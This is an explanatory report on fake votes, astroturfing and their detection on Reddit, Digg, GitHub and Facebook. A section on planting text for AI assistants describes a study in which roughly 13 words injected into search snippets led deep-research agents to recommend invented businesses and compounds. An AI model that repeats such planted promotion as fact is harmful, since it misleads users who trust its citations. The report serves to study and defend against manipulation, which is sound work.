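Fake votes can raise any content in a ranking, at least at first. McGregor and Harper's stories were invented but still reached the top of the page. However, platforms can look for accounts that repeatedly vote for the same things. Faking votes also costs more in larger communities.

Content written to fit a learned model of a community's tastes leaves no such pattern, but it may get no votes, and the gains measured so far are modest. Meta's trained advert writer raised click-through rates by 6.7%, while a single random upvote in 2013 raised the average Reddit post's score by 11%. Clicks and scores are only roughly comparable, but the figures suggest that an early upvote can help as much as better wording.

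The two methods could strengthen each other, because fake votes would get a post its first readers and fitted content would persuade more of those readers to vote. Suppose ten fake votes go to an ordinary post with a k of 0.5. By the formula above, they bring in ten real votes. If better-fitted text makes each reader 20% more likely to upvote, k rises to 0.6 and the same ten fake votes bring in 15 real ones, an increase of 50%. The manipulator could also reach the same score with fewer fake accounts, which would leave less for a platform to detect.

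Evidence suggests that the quality of content limits what added votes can do. Among the articles that got noticed in Stoddard's data, the correlation between estimated quality and score ranged from 0.54 in r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News, and mediocre articles rarely became the most popular. But when Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity rankings in an online music market, the false popularity became real over time, according to Glenski and Weninger. Added votes probably help most with content that is good enough to succeed but not certain to, and a model of community preferences could help someone produce that kind of content in quantity.

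Fake votes could also damage the models that predict community preferences. A model trained on manipulated scores would learn to favour whatever the manipulators promoted, and its errors would affect anyone who used it to write or choose posts.

Nobody appears to have measured the combination of fitted posts and added votes. The vote experiments used whatever posts people submitted, and the Zurich team, which posted fitted replies on r/changemyview, did not report adding votes to them. Mehta and colleagues suggested training simulated accounts to promote disinformation and seeing which strategies they learned, but left this to future work. A direct test would compare ordinary and fitted posts, each with and without a few added votes. To avoid deceiving an existing community, researchers could run it with volunteers on a purpose-built site, as Salganik, Dodds and Watts did with songs.

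## Known cases of vote and ranking manipulation

Outside experiments, most of the evidence on manipulation comes from people who got caught or who acted openly. The known cases therefore overrepresent careless manipulators. They also seldom show how much a campaign gained, because nobody knows how well the same content would have done without the manipulation.

### Voting together and voting twice

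Digg, which launched in 2004, let users share links and vote them up (a "digg") or down (a "bury"). The links with the most upvotes appeared on its front page, according to Harvard's *5 things you need to know about the rise and fall*. On 25 August 2010, Digg released a poorly received redesign. In open protest, some users filled the front page with links to Reddit, Digg's main rival. The journalist Mathew Ingram gave this as one reason Reddit gained momentum at the time.

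According to *Digg v4 and lessons not learned* (Farquhar, 2026), the redesign led Digg to lose 90% of its value and users in about six weeks. The protest can explain only part of that loss, since the changes that provoked it also gave people a reason to leave. Ingram thought Digg had mostly fallen behind competitors such as Twitter. The protesters were apparently real users voting for what they wanted to see, but their votes show why fake votes work, since a group that votes together can beat a larger number of people who vote separately.

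The best-known case on Reddit involves a scientist who posted as Unidan. He was so popular that users had given him more than 16 years' worth of Reddit Gold, a paid subscription, according to The Daily Dot. In 2014 Reddit shadow-banned him for voting with at least five other accounts. An administrator said he had used them to upvote his own posts and comments, and to downvote people he was arguing with and posts submitted at about the same time as his. He admitted it, according to Motherboard's *Reddit's Favorite Scientist Just Got Banned for Cheating the Site*.

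Downvoting competitors made the scheme more effective. Suppose two new posts each have a score of 1, and five accounts upvote one and downvote the other, so that their scores become 6 and −4. Under Reddit's old "hot" formula, as Miller gave it, the first post ranks as if it had been submitted 9.7 hours later, and the second as if it had been submitted 7.5 hours earlier. The ten votes put two posts that would otherwise have tied about 17 hours apart.

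It is unclear how much vote manipulation helped Unidan. Motherboard wrote that five quick upvotes are enough to push a post towards success, but nobody tested that on his posts, and his fans would probably have upvoted many of them anyway.

Other Reddit cases rest on accusations. Reddit blacklisted Quickmeme, a site for making captioned pictures, over what Digital Trends' *Quickmeme gets blacklisted from Reddit for trying to game the system* called apparent vote manipulation. Quickmeme had an obvious motive, since r/AdviceAnimals, a subreddit for such pictures, had about 2.6 million readers who might click through to the site.

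The Daily Dot reported that in 2013 a moderator of r/news banned links to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, over alleged vote manipulation and spamming. One sign he described was users repeatedly linking to the same site, and as a rule of thumb he suspected spam when far more than 10% of a frequent poster's links went there. That pattern can indicate promotion, but it does not show that anyone faked votes. Many users opposed the moderator and called for his removal.

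In April 2018, Reddit announced that it would publish a list of accounts it suspected of links to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll factory". Its security teams had identified them while the US Congress was investigating election interference, according to Global Voices' *In the Fight Against Pro-Kremlin Bots, Tech Companies Are Suspending Regular Users* (2018). The article adds that not all the users Reddit banned had provable links to the Kremlin. The list is better evidence of which accounts were present than of how their votes affected rankings.

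### Fake stars on GitHub

The largest measured case is on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Users can "star" a project, or repository, to bookmark it or show appreciation. Developers look at star counts when choosing software, as do investors when judging start-ups.

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. The first was an account that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else. The second was lockstep voting, in which a group of accounts votes on the same items at nearly the same times. To detect lockstep voting, they looked for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories in which each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days.

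The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, some of them on popular projects whose owners had probably never asked for them. To find the repositories that had probably run a campaign, the researchers kept only those where fake stars made up more than 10% of all stars and where, in at least one month, more than 50 fake stars made up more than half of the new ones. That left 18,617 repositories and 301,000 accounts.

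Nobody outside GitHub can check directly whether a star is fake, so these figures include some false positives. But 90% of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. The method also found 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that other investigators had already exposed.

Most of the campaigns were probably used to spread malware. Many of the deleted repositories had names that advertised pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. One that the researchers examined before GitHub removed it had 111 stars, and at least 109 of them appeared to be fake. It was presented as a blockchain application but stole the user's cryptocurrency. Apart from spam and malware, the repositories still online were most often AI or blockchain projects, whose owners may have wanted to look popular.

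The campaigns peaked in July 2024, when they involved about one in six of the repositories that received at least 50 stars that month. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories involved ever appeared on GitHub's Trending page, according to an archive that covers five programming languages. GitHub's ranking rule for that page evidently filtered out most of them.

The researchers also tested whether fake stars attract real ones. They compared each repository's real stars in a given month with the real and fake stars it had gained earlier, controlling for lasting differences between repositories.

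| Increase of 1% in | Change in real stars |
|---|---|
| Last month's real stars | +0.36% |
| Last month's fake stars | +0.07% |
| Fake stars from two months ago | +0.03% |
| All fake stars from three or more months ago | −0.05% |

By these estimates, doubling one month's fake stars is associated with about 5% more real stars the next month, and doubling the real stars with about 29% more. After two months, the association with fake stars turns slightly negative. These are correlations, and the researchers note that an inexperienced owner might both buy stars and run a project that few people want.

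So fake stars look like a poor investment for an honest project. The number of later stars hardly matters to a malware distributor, though, because most of the repositories were active for less than ten days and only had to look trustworthy long enough for someone to download the file.

### The return and closure of Digg

Digg founder Kevin Rose and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian announced in March 2025 that they had bought Digg and would relaunch it. The new site, which again let users vote on shared links, began an open trial in January 2026, as Hawking reported in *Digg Relaunches From the Grave With Some ‘AI Enhancements’*. The company knew that bots would be a problem. It planned to combine several ways of verifying users and considered requiring proof of product ownership to join certain communities, according to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*.

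Digg closed on 13 March. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, explained why in a letter that replaced the front page, *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026). As soon as the trial opened, his team saw spammers posting that Digg still had "link authority" with Google. Search engines treat a link from a well-established site as a sign that a page is worth showing, so spammers could use links on Digg to promote their own pages in Google's results.

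Automated accounts and AI agents arrived on Digg within hours. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside suppliers' products, but Mezzell wrote that none of it was enough. Digg could no longer trust that votes and comments were real, and it considered that trust essential to a community platform.

Mezzell's letter gave a second reason, that Digg had underestimated how attached people were to their existing communities. He called network effects "a wall" and said it was hard to persuade people to move and harder to persuade them to bring their friends. He conceded that offering an alternative to established sites had not been imaginative enough. Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) reported both the bots and the failure to find a market.

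The two problems probably made each other worse. Fake votes count for more when there are few real ones, and real users have less reason to stay if they suspect other members are bots. Mezzell did not say how many real users the site had, how many votes the banned accounts cast, or which links they promoted, so outsiders cannot tell which problem mattered more.

The example of Product Hunt, a site where people vote on new products, suggests that bots alone need not close a site. Chris Messina wrote there that Product Hunt was familiar with the same problem and worked on it every day. Product Hunt had been running since 2014 and had an established audience, but Digg had to build one from nothing while under attack.

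Mezzell cut most of the staff and said that Rose would return full-time to help rebuild. In May, Digg came back as a page of AI news, with Rose as chief executive. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reported that the new version follows 1,000 people in AI research, investment and media, chosen based on their connections on X. Rose did not explain how it would keep bots out. A fixed list should make new accounts less useful to manipulators than they were when anyone could vote, but it also means that an open community no longer chooses the news.

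### Planting text for AI assistants

The spammers on Digg wanted to influence Google, and other marketers now post in online communities to influence the answers that AI assistants give. An assistant with web search reads some of the pages it finds before replying, so it may repeat a disguised advert from a Reddit thread to someone who has never visited Reddit. Marketers call trying to appear in these replies answer-engine optimisation (AEO).

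In late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements, experimental drugs and longevity, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell many of them for unapproved uses. The moderators said companies were using the subreddit for answer engine optimization (AEO) because AI search engines increasingly take answers from Reddit, according to *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026). The moderators also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written posts.

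One of the moderators later described a suspected example to 404 Media for *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. A user posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app and asked for advice about high cholesterol. After other accounts had commented, the user added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking about it. The moderator removed the thread, believing that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments.

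If the moderator was right, this was astroturfing, meaning promotion disguised as the independent opinion of ordinary people. But the moderators only inferred the companies' identities and the use of bots, and nobody has shown that any AI assistant changed its answers as a result. The clearest effect was that the subreddit's members could no longer start discussions on a popular subject.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech measured what such a campaign could achieve against AI systems that run many web searches and write a report with citations. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, dating apps and how to cancel a cable subscription, through three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model.

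Different questions on the same topic often led to the same few Reddit threads or YouTube videos, so a manipulator would not need to guess a user's exact question. For each system and topic, the researchers picked the user-written page that came up most often. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented business to that page's snippet (the short extract shown by the search engine), without posting anything online. In one test, the software added a sentence recommending a made-up restaurant, Sol Azteca, under a link to an r/austinfood thread. The system's report then described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

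| System | Runs in which the altered result reached the system | Share of those runs in which the report named the invented business | Share of all runs in which it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The study's abstract gives the figures in the middle column, 38% to 51%, as its main result, but they cover only the runs in which the altered text reached the system. Across all runs, about one in five to one in three reports named the business.

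When the altered text reached Co-STORM, its reports recommended a fake roadside-assistance service in 67% of cases and a fake cryptocurrency in 30%. For STORM, the figures were 100% and 0%. The researchers suspect that the model was less likely to accept claims about an unknown cryptocurrency.

The test made manipulation easier by always including the added words in the snippet. A real search engine chooses a few words from a long thread and could easily leave out a planted comment. In a harder test, the researchers put about 130 words of promotion at the end of full Reddit threads, on three pages per topic. Between 18% and 31% of all reports still named the invented business or product. The researchers did not measure how often moderators would have removed the comments first.

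After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a supplements subreddit reported that people were already trying this. Zhang and colleagues then tested 460 questions adapted from communities that discuss supplements and mostly unapproved substances, planting text that promoted a nonexistent compound. The text reached the system in 99 cases, and 46 of the 460 reports (10%) mentioned the compound. That rate is lower than for restaurants, but the consequences of bad advice are worse.

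The number of ordinary users such planting could reach depends on the assistant. The Cornell researchers quote an industry analysis of more than 4 billion citations, which found that Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI summaries. In their own test, however, user-written pages made up 12% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and only 3 of 748 from OpenAI's equivalent. They could not test the attack on either system because that would have required posting false advice on the live web.

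Other tests also found little use of Reddit. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), only 18 of the 4,932 citations that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave when asked for advice pointed to Reddit. Both models preferred official sites, such as those of tax and health authorities. GPT-5 is no longer current, and the study queried the models through OpenAI's programming interface, so ChatGPT itself may behave differently. But marketers' motive for planting text depends on what they believe assistants read, and they may overestimate how much assistants use Reddit.

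### Which comments Reddit's own AI search selects

Reddit Answers, Reddit's own AI search, finds relevant Reddit threads, selects comments from them and combines these into one reply with quotations and links. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* examined which comments it selects. Agam Goyal, who also led the VASTU study, and two colleagues took 10,000 questions from 20 subreddits that give advice or support. They put each question to Reddit Answers three times and collected the 14.68 million comments in the threads behind its replies.

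They then compared selected comments with others from the same thread, so that differences in topic or popularity between threads could not affect the result.

| Feature | Selected comments | Other comments, or all comments where marked |
|---|---|---|
| Median score rank within the thread (0 lowest, 1 highest) | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Replying directly to the post, not to another comment | 92% | 53% (all) |
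| Median time after the post | 1.2 hours | 5.9 hours |
| Score of zero or below | 0.5% | 5.1% (all) |

Score was the strongest predictor. With position, length and age held fixed, a rise of one standard deviation in a comment's score rank, or roughly 30 percentile points, multiplied its odds of selection by 2.88. That would raise a 5% chance of selection to about 13%.

Formal comments and comments that told people what they should do were also more likely to be selected, while comments based on personal experience were less likely to be. The comments' scores and positions accounted for only part of these differences.

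The replies then removed most of the remaining signs of personal experience. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the words in the quoted comments and 0.06% in the replies. A reader who sees "I took this and my pain stopped" can at least wonder who wrote it, but if Reddit Answers turns it into general advice, the reader loses that clue unless they follow the link.

The results suggest that a fake vote on Reddit could now both raise a comment in its thread and improve its chance of reaching people through Reddit Answers. But the audit did not add any votes, so it can't show that a higher score causes Reddit Answers to select a comment. Comments that answer a question well probably attract votes and also suit the search system. The researchers' checks suggest that such hidden factors do not explain their main findings, but only an experiment could settle this.

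A manipulator would also have trouble relying on a single thread. When the researchers repeated a question, Reddit Answers used exactly the same threads 42% of the time for questions from larger subreddits and 25% of the time for those from smaller ones. The most frequently used 1% of threads appeared in at most 5% of the replies. The Cornell researchers found far more repetition, but they deliberately asked similar questions about the same topics.

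### The cases by method

In the 2010 Digg protest, users who were apparently real coordinated their own votes. The other cases involve casting fake votes, planting promotional text, or fitting text to a model that has learned what a community rewards. The table leaves out the Internet Research Agency accounts because it is unclear which method, if any, they used to affect rankings.

| Case | Who was responsible | Method | Evidence |
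|---|---|---|---|
| Digg front page, 2010 | protesting users | coordinated votes, apparently real | the protest was public |
| Quickmeme and RT on Reddit | people promoting the sites, allegedly | fake votes | accusations |
| Unidan, 2014 | a popular Reddit user | fake votes | his admission |
| GitHub stars, 2019–2024 | repository owners, many probably spreading malware | fake votes | statistical patterns and later deletions |
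| Digg, 2026 | spammers and automated accounts | fake votes and planted text | the company's statement |
| r/biohackers, 2026 | sellers of peptides and hormones, allegedly | planted text | moderators' statements |
| Changed AI answers, 2026 | Cornell researchers, in a simulation | planted text | a published experiment |
| r/changemyview, 2024–2025 | University of Zurich researchers | fitted text, in one of three conditions | the researchers' disclosure |

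The tests on r/netsec and r/UnitedKingdom also used fake votes.

Of these cases, only the r/changemyview experiment used text fitted with a model that had learned from a community's past rewards. Academics ran the experiment, and the fitted text earned fewer deltas than text from general-purpose models. None of the cases is evidence that a company, criminal group or government has used the method.

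The absence of known cases is weak evidence that nobody uses a learned model to write posts that a community will reward. Fake votes are discovered because they leave traces, such as several accounts that belong to one person or hundreds of accounts that star the same repositories. Planted adverts eventually have to name a product. A post written using such a model can earn genuine votes, and it need not mention a product if its purpose is to build an account's reputation or spread an opinion.

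Investigators would also struggle to tell whether a campaign they had caught used a learned model. The companies on r/biohackers might have written their posts by hand, asked a chatbot for them, or chosen them with a model trained on the subreddit's votes, and the finished posts could look the same in all three cases. On r/changemyview, the moderators learned about the experiment from the researchers, after it had run for about four months.

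Manipulation is also harder to study on platforms that keep voting records private. He and colleagues could search all of GitHub for it because a public archive records who starred what and when. Reddit doesn't publish who voted for a post, so outsiders can't run the same search there.

Manipulators might also not have bothered to train models of what communities reward. General-purpose models already write persuasive text, and fake votes can push up a post regardless of how well it is written. VASTU, whose data and code make it cheap to train a model of community preferences, appeared only in 2026.

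If each campaign that used fitted text had a 2% chance of exposure, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be about 82% for ten campaigns (0.98^10), 13% for 100 and 2% for 200. The 2% chance of exposure is only an assumption, but at that rate the lack of known cases would be evidence against hundreds of campaigns and almost no evidence against a handful.

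## Detecting fake votes and coordinated accounts

Platforms look for manipulation in single accounts, in groups of accounts that act together, and in the text that accounts post. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey of the field, divides detection in a similar way. Fake votes are easiest to find at the group level. A vote contains no text to analyze, and one account's votes look much like another's, but fifty accounts that keep voting for the same posts at nearly the same times are unlikely to be acting independently.

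### Single accounts

An account's age, sign-up details and habits are evidence about who runs it. A platform can train a classifier on accounts that its staff have labelled fake or genuine, then use it to classify the rest. Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues argue in *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks* that such a classifier misses attacks the staff failed to label. It may also classify an old account as genuine after a manipulator has hijacked it. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) proposes watching for changes in an account's behaviour instead. For example, an account that posted about gardening for six years and now recommends the same mattress every day may have a new owner.

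Published accuracy figures for bot detectors tend to be too high because researchers often compare bots with randomly chosen users. Most of those users rarely post, so a detector can do well by flagging anyone who posts a lot. The survey recommends comparing bots with genuine users who post just as often. It also recommends testing detectors on data collected after their training data, because detectors often fail once bots change.

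Some people also behave like bots on purpose. *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot* (Graham and Carlon, 2026) studied the mass posting of a mushroom emoji on Reddit. It found that people post repetitively for many reasons and sometimes by hand, so repetition doesn't prove automation.

### Proof that a person is present

On 25 March 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would ask some accounts to prove that a person was behind them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reported that Reddit asks only accounts that show signs of automation, and may restrict those that fail. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes three kinds of check.

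| Check | What it shows | Reddit's plan in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey, such as Face ID or a fingerprint | somebody was at the device | use first |
| Biometric service, such as World ID | a distinct person, without a name | under consideration |
| Government ID, handled by an outside company | a particular named person | only where the law requires it |

Huffman called the passkey the most lightweight method because somebody has to touch or look at the device, according to Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026). But a passkey doesn't show that two accounts belong to two people, so it does little against one person who votes from several accounts. It also doesn't show who writes the posts. Reddit has no sitewide rule against AI-written text and lets each community decide whether to allow it.

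Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) argues that the University of Zurich's accounts on r/changemyview would have passed the human check, since a researcher was behind each one. That is probably right, but the post also describes the accounts as uncaught, when Reddit had in fact shadow-banned 21 of the first 34 within two weeks. Reddit's other methods evidently detected something about them.

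Many users worried about privacy, and several said they would leave if Reddit made ID checks mandatory. Users also worried about mistakes. One said Instagram had wrongly flagged her as automated and she could not get her account back even after sending in videos of herself. Others feared that people would report accounts with unpopular opinions as bots, because Reddit planned to use such reports, including informal accusations in comments, as evidence.

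### Lockstep voting

Facebook published two methods for finding groups of accounts that act together. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) looks for fake likes on Facebook Pages, the public profiles of businesses, bands and other organisations. It defines a suspicious group as at least n users who all liked the same m or more Pages, with the likes on each Page falling within a set period, such as a week. The period can start at a different time for each Page, so the group may like one Page in January and another in July. A looser version also counts users who liked only most of the Pages. The search for fake GitHub stars described earlier used a test of the same form.

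CopyCatch limits how quickly a group of accounts can like the same Pages without being detected. Beutel and colleagues illustrated this with thresholds of 20 accounts, 5 Pages and one week, which were not Facebook's real settings. Under these thresholds, once a group has four liked Pages in common, it can give any further Page only about three likes a day before CopyCatch can detect it, even if the group has 1,000 accounts.

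Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught in February 2013 and found deceit in all of them. Only five involved fake accounts. In 13, malicious browser extensions had made the likes from real people's accounts, and the other four involved malware, stolen passwords or trickery. Most of these accounts had a real owner who could have passed a test to show they were human.

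A year later, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to actions that an account can repeat. Their system, SynchroTrap, ran at Facebook and Instagram and worked in six steps:

1. Take one kind of action at a time, such as liking Pages or uploading photos.
2. Record each action as an account, a time and an object. The object is either the target, such as the Page, or the source, such as the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection).
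3. Match two accounts' actions if they share an object and happened within a short time of each other, such as an hour.
4. Divide the number of matches by the total number of actions the two accounts took, counting each matched pair once. This gives a similarity between 0 and 1.
5. Link every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and treat accounts joined by a chain of links as one group.
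6. Discard groups of fewer than 200 accounts.

Facebook kept the thresholds secret. To see why a threshold can separate accomplices from strangers, suppose that a site has 10,000 posts and two accounts each vote on 30 of them. If they choose independently and at random, they will share

30 × 30 ÷ 10,000 = 0.09 posts

on average. Only about one pair in twelve would share any post at all. The chance of sharing 25 is roughly 3 in 10^65, so coincidence would not produce such a pair even among the 5 million billion pairs that 100 million accounts can form. If all 25 shared votes also match in time, the similarity is 25 ÷ (30 + 30 − 25), or 0.71.

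This is strong evidence that something connects the two accounts, but the connection may be innocent. Real people don't pick at random from the whole site, and the expected overlap rises quickly as the set they pick from shrinks.

| Posts both accounts choose from | Expected shared posts, at 30 votes each |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 9 |
| 36 | 25 |

Two regulars of a small subreddit with only 36 new posts would vote on 25 of the same posts by chance. The timing of their votes helps distinguish them from accomplices. If each regular votes at a random moment in the 24 hours after a post appears, their votes fall within an hour of each other about 8% of the time. About 2 of the 25 shared votes would then match, for a similarity of about 0.03. In practice, most people vote while a post is fresh, so the real similarity would be higher.

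### What SynchroTrap found and missed

Cao and colleagues published the results for August 2013. Facebook's security team inspected random samples of the accounts to see how many were malicious.

| Action | Groups | Accounts | Confirmed malicious in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
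| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook's existing tools had missed about three-quarters of the accounts that SynchroTrap found through Page likes, and an even larger share of those it found through follows and logins. The existing tools mostly looked for sudden bursts of activity, while SynchroTrap could find accounts that acted together slowly.

The last column shows how many of the accounts SynchroTrap detected were malicious, but not how many malicious accounts it missed. It is certain to miss some, because it ignores groups of fewer than 200 accounts. Facebook chose that minimum because almost everyone in larger groups turned out to be malicious. On Reddit, the same minimum would miss small groups that can dominate a subreddit. The popular user Unidan manipulated votes with about five extra accounts, and the security researchers who got posts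 to the front page of r/netsec used 50.

SynchroTrap also used shared infrastructure as evidence, since manipulators often run many accounts from a few machines. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) showed that such evidence can expose accounts controlled by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, even when the accounts have posted nothing malicious. A shared IP address is weak evidence by itself, because some addresses in Facebook's data served more than 100,000 people a day.

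An account's position in the friendship network is weaker evidence. Cao and colleagues ran a separate program that ranks Facebook accounts by how well their friendships connect them to genuine users. About 80% of the accounts that SynchroTrap had caught installing apps ranked in the bottom quarter. Others ranked in the middle or near the top, which the researchers attributed to attackers hijacking well-connected accounts. This kind of evidence is less useful to Reddit, because its users mostly join communities instead of adding friends.

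Later researchers have extended the lockstep idea beyond votes and likes. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) links accounts through any behaviour they share and tests the method in five case studies. Language models have since made some of those links less useful. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of influence operations on Telegram, points out that campaigns used to repeat their wording, but a model can now paraphrase or translate every message at no cost.

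Lockstep detection should hold up better for votes, because accounts used to raise a post must all vote for it. They can vote at different times, but spreading the votes out makes them less useful while the post is new.

### The cost of mistaking fans for fakes

*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that not all coordination comes from manipulation. The users who filled Digg's front page with links to Reddit in 2010 were apparently real, and so are fans who get a notification whenever their favourite musician posts and all upvote within minutes. Because those fans vote on the same posts at about the same time, they can look just like a vote ring.

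If a platform deletes votes from a musician's fans, it silences the community's most active members and hides a post that people really like. If it also punishes the musician, anyone could harm a rival by sending fake votes to the rival's posts. Discounting suspicious votes is therefore safer than punishing whoever received them.

On a large site, even a low error rate can affect many genuine users. In the SynchroTrap results, error rates of 1% for Page likes and 0.3% for follows imply that the system wrongly caught about 9,000 accounts in one month. Reddit had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them each day, it would flag about 121,000 people, more than the 100,000 bot accounts Reddit says it removes daily.

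Facebook reduced the harm by giving suspected accounts a puzzle that is hard for computers to solve, and by cancelling only the actions that matched those of the rest of the group. The drawback of this gentler response was that between 5% and 15% of the accounts caught in each category were caught twice, because either the attackers or the accounts' real owners had solved the puzzles.

### What Reddit reported in 2026

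Huffman wrote on 16 June that Reddit was revoking nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* (2026). He did not describe how Reddit identifies them.

On 6 July Reddit said its automated systems had caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter. It was using language models to find "highly subtle, coordinated patterns of fake behavior and artificial hype", according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026). The main target was covert marketing by brands that want AI chatbots to repeat their claims. Volunteer moderators made more than 52% of post and comment removals in the second half of 2025, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026).

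News reports differ on what Reddit improved. The Star and Social Media Today wrote that users saw 20% less spam than a year earlier, while Engadget gave the comparison as the previous three months. Social Media Today also reported that false positives had fallen by more than 40%, but Engadget wrote that the 40% fall was in users' exposure to harmful content, so it is unclear whether Reddit now makes fewer mistakes.

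None of these figures measures how many fake votes Reddit misses. The two million votes it revokes each day could be nearly all of the fake votes or less than half of them.

| Share of fake votes that Reddit catches | Fake votes left standing each day |
|---|---|
| 95% | 105,000 |
| 80% | 500,000 |
| 50% | 2 million |
| 20% | 8 million |

The number of revoked votes can rise or fall because of a change in either manipulation or detection, so the count alone does not show which changed. Reddit attributed the growth in the spam it caught to better tools rather than more spam, but it published nothing that would let outsiders check.

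When Reddit banned 944 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2018, it said that 282 of them had earned any karma and that routine moderation had already removed 145 of those, according to Novaknown. Routine moderation had therefore missed almost half of the accounts with karma until a special investigation found them. These figures give only a hint of how much moderation misses, because they cover accounts instead of votes, come from one operation, are eight years old and leave out any accounts that the investigation also missed.

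The speed of detection also matters. If ten fake votes bring a post ten real ones before Reddit revokes them, the post keeps the real votes, and readers have already seen it near the top of the page. A marketer told Bloomberg, in an article published by The Star, that Reddit had taken down some of her agency's posts, but also that ChatGPT had cited some posts within a day of their creation.

Reddit could measure how many fake votes it misses by having staff cast a known number of them and recording how many survive and for how long. Staff could avoid deceiving a real community by voting on posts made for the purpose on test pages.

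### Reports from other platforms

Other companies also publish mostly counts of what they removed. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it took down 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025. It also disrupted covert influence networks from Russia, Iran and China, including an Iranian network in which some accounts posed as political scientists and others amplified their posts. Meta says it broke up the Iranian network before it had built a real audience, which is more informative than a count of accounts.

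Meta also reports an error rate, which is less common. It says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter, except during a short period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals. But people produced hundreds of billions of items, so a rate just under 0.1% would mean about 200 million mistakes. The rate also doesn't show what share of removals were wrong, because it compares mistakes with everything people posted.

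In October 2026, before the American midterm elections, X suspended over 13,000 accounts from networks with links to Russia, China and Iran. Novaknown, which relayed that figure from Al Jazeera, found no reports of Reddit taking down an influence operation from 2024 to 2026. Reddit may have had fewer such operations, caught them without announcing it or missed them.

### Judging the text

Software that detects AI-written text usually looks for statistical signs of a language model. One well-known method, DetectGPT, makes small changes to a passage and checks whether a language model finds the altered versions less probable than the original, which tends to happen when a model wrote the passage. A short comment provides little evidence for such a test. According to *TeleTwin*, these detectors have limited reliability on short social media posts in several languages, and they judge one message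 at a time, so they can't detect a coordinated campaign.

Detection is also difficult when AI-written comments are rare. The Zurich researchers posted 10 to 15 comments a day in a subreddit that receives about 7,000. On short comments, few detectors can catch 90% of the AI-written ones while wrongly flagging only 1% of the human ones. If the Zurich comments were the only AI-written ones, even a detector that accurate would flag about 11 of them and 70 written by people each day, so six out of seven flagged comments would be human.

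Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether a post is deceptive, which matters more on most of Reddit. Someone who uses a chatbot to polish a comment in their second language isn't misrepresenting their opinion, but a marketer who writes a fake review by hand is. Reddit's search for artificial hype is more relevant because it looks for the purpose of the posts, though sincere enthusiasm can read the same way.

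### The knife forums

One hobbyist's attempt to find paid promotion shows how little outsiders can prove. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh collected 51,129 comments from six knife subreddits and used a small language model to identify the brands they named. He wanted to know whether a few accounts were steering the threads where people ask what to buy.

He scored each of the 987 accounts with at least ten comments on how often it named brands, with extra weight for naming the same brand each time, and selected the top 49 (5%). He then kept every brand mention in place and shuffled the account names among the mentions 1,000 times. This showed how many of the mentions in buying threads the 49 accounts would be expected to write based on their overall posting alone.

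The 49 accounts wrote 11.3% of the 1,471 mentions in buying threads, compared with 7.9% expected by chance, an excess of about 50 mentions. For one brand, they wrote 31% of the mentions, compared with an expected 8%, though that figure is based on far fewer comments. Vijeh had found no effect in an earlier version of the data, which he collected before most of the replies arrived.

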